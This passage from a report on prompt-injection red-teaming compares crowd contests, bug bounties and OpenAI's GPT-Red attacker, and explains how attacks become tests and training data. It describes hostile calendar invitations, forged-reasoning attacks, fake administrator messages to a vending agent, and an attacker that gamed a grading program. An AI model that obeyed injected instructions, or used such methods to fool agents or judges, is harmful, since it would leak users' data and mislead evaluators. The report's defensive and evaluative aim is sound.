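| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% |
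| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% |

When Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in outside content, the rate for Beam fell to 0.3%. Reflection then had Gray Swan attack Beam in 85 scenarios based on real work by coding and personal agents, with up to 200 attempts at each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the search could find a successful attack in most scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, so their results can't be used to measure the size of the gap. But a developer who saw only the 3.1% rate would have had little warning of the second result. Reflection says that a rate of zero in the first test doesn't mean that all other attacks would fail.

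An old attack can stop working even though the underlying weakness remains. Developers may have trained the model on that attack or similar ones, or the attack may have relied on a quirk of an older model, such as the markers it used to separate its instructions from other text. In both cases, an attacker who rewrites the message may succeed again. CAISI argues that contests are especially useful once models resist known static attacks, because ordinary benchmarks then have little left to measure.

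The late-2025 attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference is probably real progress, but contest entrants had also made 19,600 attempts to break Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to break Gemini 3 Pro.

Keeping an old model in every new round would help to separate the two explanations. Here are some invented results.

| | First round's attacks | Latest round's attacks |
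|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 36% |
| New model | 2% | 12% |

The new model looks ten times as safe as the old one on the first round's attacks, and three times as safe on the latest attacks. It has improved, but most of the apparent tenfold advantage came from using outdated attacks.

A high score on old attacks is much easier to interpret. If a model still follows a message that has been public for two years, as Inkling 1T did in 43.4% of episodes, it has a weakness that anyone can find. Old attacks are therefore worth keeping as a minimum standard.

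### From one invitation to sixty tests

A contest attack comes with a scenario and a judge, but a bounty report only describes one success in a live product, so someone has to build the scenario and judge for it. An example is the calendar attack from the account of bug bounties, in which instructions in the title of a meeting invitation make an agent email a tax file to a stranger. The numbers below are invented.

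Staff must first find out why the attack works. They change one thing at a time and run each version repeatedly. As the hunter wrote it, the attack succeeds in 12 of 20 runs. Without its claim to come from the developer, it succeeds in 11, so the claim hardly matters. When the harness labels invitation titles as text from outsiders, the attack succeeds in none, so the missing label was a large part of the cause. A confirmation screen would also have stopped the leak, but the agent would still have tried to send the file, so the test should record the attempt and the leak separately.

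Staff next build a copy of the product that can't hurt anyone. The copy needs an invented calendar, mailbox and tax file, and the same tools, permissions and default settings as the original. Staff then run the hunter's attack in the copy. If the attack works 60% of the time in the product but 10% in the copy, the copy lacks something important, perhaps the twenty ordinary appointments that surrounded the malicious one.

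A test that contains only the hunter's text will catch only that text. Staff might write five wordings, put each in four places that a stranger controls (the title, the location, the description and the sender's display name), and combine these with three ordinary requests from the user, which makes 60 tests. The engineers who fix the flaw should not see all of them, or their fix may work on little beyond the tests they saw. Reflection used failures from earlier rounds of its hired red teaming to train Beam, and a developer that does this needs variants left out of training to find out whether the model also resists attacks it was not trained on.

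The 60 tests also need harmless controls, because an agent that never opened the calendar would pass them all. Nemotron 3 Ultra had one of the lower hijacking rates in Reflection's test, but it completed only 60.8% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Reflection attributes the low hijacking rate partly to the model not acting at all. Some controls should be ordinary invitations. Others should look a little like attacks, such as an invitation that asks everyone to bring last month's figures, or a request from the user to send the tax file to an accountant. The agent should handle these normally.

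Finally, staff run every test ten times, before and after the fix.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The hunter's text in the title | 58% | 0% |
| New wordings in the title | 41% | 2% |
| The same wordings in the location | 37% | 36% |
| Harmless requests completed | 96% | 95% |

If the company had tested only the hunter's text, it would have closed the report as fixed. The larger set shows that the fix works on titles, including wordings the engineers hadn't seen, but not on locations. The engineers probably labelled only the title when they should have labelled the whole invitation.

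When the company adds these tests to its main suite, it should count them all as one flaw. Otherwise, 60 calendar tests could outweigh a handful of tests for password theft just because someone had more time to write them.

### Who benefits from the results

AI developers paid for both 2025 contests, helped shape the second, and received attack data that outsiders can't see. They then report results on Gray Swan's benchmarks in their system cards. Hiding the model names made it hard for entrants to favour a sponsor, but developers still have some control over what outsiders learn. A company can leave an embarrassing result out of its card, and only someone with access to the private benchmark could supply the missing result.

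Gray Swan has the most roles. It runs the contests, chooses which attacks enter the benchmarks, keeps most of the attack texts private, and sells testing to the companies whose models it ranks. Reflection's release of its Beam model involved Gray Swan in three ways. Reflection bought an evaluation of Beam from Gray Swan, reported Beam's results from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and is co-sponsoring IPI Black.

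Gray Swan told entrants on its page for the spring 2025 challenge that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks" and that they were helping the labs secure their models. According to Reflection's November 2026 report, the models behind Shade learned from attack techniques that Gray Swan took from the Arena. This doesn't contradict the promise, because Shade attacks models and the promise was about defences. The report doesn't say which contests the techniques came from. Still, the entrants' work now improves a product that Gray Swan sells, and someone who read the 2025 page might reasonably have expected only the labs and the UK AI Security Institute to benefit.

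Reflection warns that different companies' results should be compared with caution because Gray Swan trained the injection attacker against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses may miss Beam's, which would make Beam look safer than it is. Claude may also face a harder test than its competitors.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, could check some of this. They were to receive the full late-2025 data, including the attacks that developers and customers can't see. They could rerun a random sample on every model, publish the results for each source of attacks, and report how far their figures differ from Gray Swan's. Both helped with the contest, so they aren't fully independent, but neither sells a model or a testing service.

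## How crowds compare with automated attackers

A language model can write an attack, read the agent's response and try again, which is most of what a contest entrant does. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to do this, and published a paper of the same name. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the late-2025 contest for indirect attacks, compared with 13% for human entrants. The Decoder made a stronger claim in the headline of *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, saying the method was "working better than humans ever did".

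The people who built GPT-Red know the human contests well. The Tensor Trust paper and the study that compared 500 people with a fixed template both have first authors who also worked on GPT-Red.

### Training the attacker and its targets together

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded results more likely. In each round, the training software picked a task, a model to carry it out (the defender), a place for the attack and a harmful goal. For example, the task might be to answer a question from the user's mail, with the attack in the body of one email.

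GPT-Red receives the user's latest message and the email it may change. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender model, and revises it based on the result until it settles on a version or runs out of time. Software then checks that the final version stays within the rules, and the harness runs the defender on it. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harm occurs. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well just by refusing to read mail. Training then updates both models before the next round.

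When trained against only one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors tended to settle on a narrow type of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In an experiment with nine of them, attacks written for one defender didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor its text. Early in training, the attacks simply told the defenders to disregard earlier instructions. More elaborate attacks appeared later, as the defenders learned to resist the simple ones.

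Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, relies more directly on people because it learned from attacks by Arena entrants. A contest can therefore improve automated attackers as well as the target models.

According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan also uses Arena data to train Cygnal, its software for blocking attacks. But the company assured spring 2025 entrants that it didn't train its defences on their attacks. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the data came from other contests.

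### What the 13% measures

The announcement describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but it cannot be the share in which entrants broke GPT-5.1 at least once. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from the contest has 109 attacks that had broken GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so entrants must have broken it in at least 13. That is about 32% of the contest's 41 scenarios, and the share of those GPT-5.1 faced must be higher, because it joined only for the second main wave and faced fewer than 41.

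The paper calls the figure an average attack success rate, which could mean several things. It is unlikely to be the share of all attempts that succeeded, since no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%. It is also unlikely to be the success rate of GPT-5.1's 109 attacks on a second run, because at least half of the attacks that had broken a GPT model worked on that model again.

It may be the success rate of a broader set of human attacks, many of them written for other models. The researchers say they took environments containing human attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. If the 13% is the share of the original attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, it partly measures transfer, and some of the authors weren't trying to break that model at all. However, the announcement says that the people were attacking GPT-5.1. (In the contest as a whole, 12.8% of submissions succeeded,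 which may be a coincidence.)

Under any of these readings, the human figure seems to describe a typical attack, while the 84% describes the attack GPT-Red chose after testing others. Testing made a large difference in OpenAI's results with an ordinary GPT-5.5. The model did about as well as the people when prompted to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could first try its attacks on GPT-5.1.

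The conditions also differed in other ways.

| | Human contest | GPT-Red on the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for GPT-5.1 | Those in the second main wave | Number not stated |
| Tries | As many as time allowed | Limit not stated |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | Can include a full record of the run, judges' feedback and word probabilities |
| Scripts | Forbidden | Allowed |
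| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.1 | Off | Not stated |
| Reply must hide the attack | In most scenarios | Not stated |

Seeing the agent's word probabilities could give GPT-Red a considerable advantage over entrants. Two failed attacks may produce the same summary of the inbox, so an entrant can't tell which was closer to working. The probabilities can show that the agent almost made the harmful tool call in one of them, so that attack is the one to improve. GPT-Red can also write a program to test many variants at once, which entrants may not do.

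The concealment rule could matter even more. On the most robust models in the contest, between 24% and 46% of the attempts that produced the harmful action also passed the check on the agent's reply. If this rule applied to the human figure but not to GPT-Red's, removing it might multiply the human figure by two to four. Even quadrupling the human figure of 13% gives only 52%, so removing the rule probably wouldn't close the gap by itself.

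GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than any other model, but this may explain less of the 13% figure than one would expect. The figure is an average success rate, which doesn't rise just because people make more attempts, and breaks in the contest came at a fairly constant rate. With more time, entrants would probably have broken GPT-5.1 in more scenarios, which would matter a great deal if the 13% were the share of scenarios broken. The main reservation is that a few extra days might have produced a template that worked in many scenarios, as happened with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

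GPT-Red is probably a much stronger attacker than the average entrant, at least when it has this much feedback. The results don't show whether it is stronger than the best entrants. For each scenario, OpenAI could test this by running the best human attack on GPT-5.1 and GPT-Red's final attack ten times each and scoring both with the same judge. It could also give a few leading entrants GPT-Red's testing tool.

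### Other tests, and what they cost

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an agent that Andon Labs had built. Staff gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It achieved all three goals on the live machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The successful attack included false details suggesting that the message came from an administrator. An attack developed in a simulation can therefore work on a real product, though few outsiders would have such a close copy to practise on.

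In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. No people took part in either test, so neither measured how a crowd would have done.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows outside text to the agent as an image, gives a rare figure for the cost of expert human attackers. Seven people recruited through a specialist company spent 144 hours on the attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked on at least one model, at about $52 each. The late-2025 contest paid less than $5 in prize money per break, but that excludes the cost of running the contest, and many of the breaks were near-copies.

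OpenAI hasn't published a price for GPT-Red, only that training it used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. That makes it expensive to build, but running another thousand attacks probably costs little. A developer that tests every new version of a model may find such a system cheaper than repeated contests, while a small company that tests one product a year would do better to hire people.

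*Render Before Reading* also pooled the attacks found by people and by two automated methods, then replayed them all on every model. A developer that can afford both kinds of attacker can do the same with no downside.

### Who first imitated the model's reasoning?

The best-known attack credited to GPT-Red is text that imitates the target's step-by-step reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement, an early version of GPT-Red "found a novel class" of direct attacks that work this way. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) also credits the early version with the discovery, and MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers hadn't seen this kind of attack before.

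People had used imitated reasoning at least a year earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, from July 2025, lists "faux reasoning" among the common strategies in the spring challenge and gives a direct attack as its example. Imitated reasoning was also the most successful strategy in the late-2025 contest. Xiangyu Qi is an author of both GPT-Red and the paper on that contest, which calls the strategy "Fake Chain of Thought", as OpenAI does.

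The GPT-Red paper makes a narrower claim in a footnote, which says the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it and credits concurrent work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The paper doesn't give the date of GPT-Red's discovery. It is also hard to know how independent the discovery was, because GPT-5.5's training data may have included published descriptions of the technique.

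GPT-Red seems to have contributed a much more effective version of the method. One example combines a realistic search result, a fictitious policy, some reasoning about that policy and a command to run. GPT-5.1 failed about 95% of the time on a collection of direct attacks from a version of GPT-Red that specialised in this method. This figure can't be compared directly with the 4.3% success rate in the late-2025 contest, which covers every attempt, including the bad ones, on 13 models.

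Ye and colleagues did more to explain why the method works. They gave agents access to a file of secrets and asked them to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the file. On most of the six OpenAI models they tested, the plain instruction worked at most 2% of the time. When they added forged reasoning, it worked between 56% and 70% of the time. In a related experiment on harmful chat requests, absurd reasons worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When they kept the argument but removed the style of a model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

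The models seem to have recognised their own reasoning by its style rather than by the labels that mark where text comes from. This would also explain why entrants in two contests and a trained attacker all found the same trick, since all were searching for attacks that worked on models with this weakness.

### From attack to training example

A successful attack becomes a training example in much the same way it becomes a test. The developer puts the attack text back into the email or web page where it appeared, has the model do the user's task, and rewards it for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. Over many examples, the model should learn to resist instructions from outsiders.

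A model trained on a small collection of attacks may learn to resist only the patterns in that collection. If all the attacks pose as messages from the developer, the model can earn every reward by ignoring text that looks like a developer's message, and still obey a calendar invitation that asks for the tax file in ordinary words. The GPT-Red paper gives this as a reason for not relying on collections of human or production attacks. They are limited in size, so a model can quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

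The late-2025 contest's 8,648 breaks would be a small training set, and smaller still without the near-copies. An automated attacker can keep supplying new examples as the model improves. OpenAI trained its Atlas browser agent against an earlier automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current agent failed to resist, and released the improved model to all users. OpenAI can also feed techniques it sees outsiders using into this process, so a good idea from a contest or bounty could lead to thousands of training examples.

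A large collection of attacks from a single attacker may still have a narrow style. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly memorise known attacks and don't recognise where text comes from. If so, a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks might learn to recognise only those attacks. The best check is to test the model on attacks from a different attacker.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Its own tests show large gains over earlier OpenAI models.

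| OpenAI's own test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct attacks that imitate reasoning | About 4% succeeded, down from 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest replica | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Types of strong attack and scenario left out of training | Between 11% and just under 50% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the late-2025 contest | None succeeded, after staff corrected one verdict |

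The fourth row is the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests, so its training taught it more than a list of known texts. Still, GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, and some of them continued to work fairly often. (OpenAI notes that errors in the tests sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score.)

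GPT-5.6's perfect result on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were months old and aimed at earlier models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The result is a useful check that GPT-5.6 resists attacks not written by GPT-Red, but it is little evidence of how the model would fare if the human attackers had another three weeks.

Outside results are less flattering: on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and that three other Claude models scored between 2.6% and 5.9%. The article doesn't say who ran the comparison, which matters if it was a competitor.

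These results don't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 the most robust of its own models, and that can be true even if Anthropic's models are harder to hijack. The outside comparison includes no earlier GPT model, so it can't show how much GPT-Red's training helped.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% of indirect attacks that succeeded matter more for an agent that reads many emails from strangers.

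The most useful evidence would come from a new contest with people attacking a model trained this way. Gray Swan held several rounds in 2026, but nobody seems to have published human success rates against GPT-5.6 or its successors. The results of IPI Black, the $300,000 contest that ended in November, might eventually include them.

### Should developers still pay for crowds?

The reasons for replacing crowds with automated attackers are mostly practical. A developer can run an automated attacker overnight on an unreleased model, without showing the model to strangers or waiting for a contest. The attacker can keep running after people would lose interest, and it can use information that no company would give the public. OpenAI argues that people can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires, and it is probably right about the volume.

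The variety of automated attacks is less certain. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that developers need red teaming to produce attacks that differ substantially from one another, as well as a high success rate. It presents an automated attacker designed to find such attacks. The attacker needs only to send text and observe the result, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. OpenAI's researchers say GPT-Red's attacks are diverse, but they base this largely on reading examples.

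Independence is a stronger reason to keep outsiders involved. OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and the replica, and it keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it. This precaution is sensible, but it means nobody else can repeat the 84% result. Gray Swan is more independent, but not completely. It says it pays for its public tracker itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells services to the developers it rates, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

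People can also think of goals that nobody has assigned. In the vending machine test, for example, staff chose all three goals. GPT-Red's developers acknowledge that people may find scenarios or types of attack that it wouldn't consider. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) infers from the instructions given in earlier exercises that people can use their judgement to turn background information into an attack, while software needs detailed instructions about methods. A bug bounty makes much better use of this advantage than a contest that assigns both the goal and the place for the attack.

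Another reason is that GPT-Red may share blind spots with the models it trains. It began as GPT-5.5, and those models come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same data. An attack that GPT-Red never produces may therefore also be missing from GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so human testers could start there. Entrants who have all read the same published techniques also have blind spots, but these are unlikely to match GPT-Red's exactly.

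Both crowds and automated attackers can exploit flaws in how attacks are judged. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the rules banned certain symbols, and the automated attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Entrants in the spring challenge used similar tricks, so developers still need to read a sample of the successful attacks from both.

OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red. The Arena's sponsors are also still interested in human attackers. The Arena relaunched three months after OpenAI announced GPT-Red, with a prize fund more than seven times that of the late-2025 contest (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

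Organisers could reasonably use software to search known scenarios thoroughly and pay people for what it misses. They could run an automated attacker on every scenario before a contest opens, then offer most of the prize money for breaks where the software failed. This would also show developers how much the crowd adds, which neither the contests nor OpenAI's comparison has measured.

### When the entrants use AI too

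The Arena bans scripts and bots, but an organiser can't easily tell whether an entrant asked a chatbot for ideas and typed the best one by hand. Dziemian and colleagues don't report how many entrants did this. Entrants must now be more tempted to do it, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 can match the human average in OpenAI's test with a single attack.

When entrants use chatbots to devise attacks, a contest measures people together with their tools. If entrants broke a model in 10 scenarios last year and its successor in 20 this year, the new model might be weaker, or the entrants might have better chatbots. Keeping an old model in every round would help distinguish these explanations, because better tools should also raise the success rate of attacks against the old model. If hundreds of people ask the same few chatbots for ideas, their attacks could also become more like one another and more like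 those generated by the developer's own software.

A strict ban on AI tools would keep the contest a measure of human skill, but it would be hard to enforce and would make the contest less realistic, because criminals can use chatbots too. An organiser could instead run an open division, where entrants can use any tool and are asked to say what they used, and a supervised division without AI. The open division would better show what a determined attacker can do, and the supervised one would show whether people still find anything that the software doesn't.
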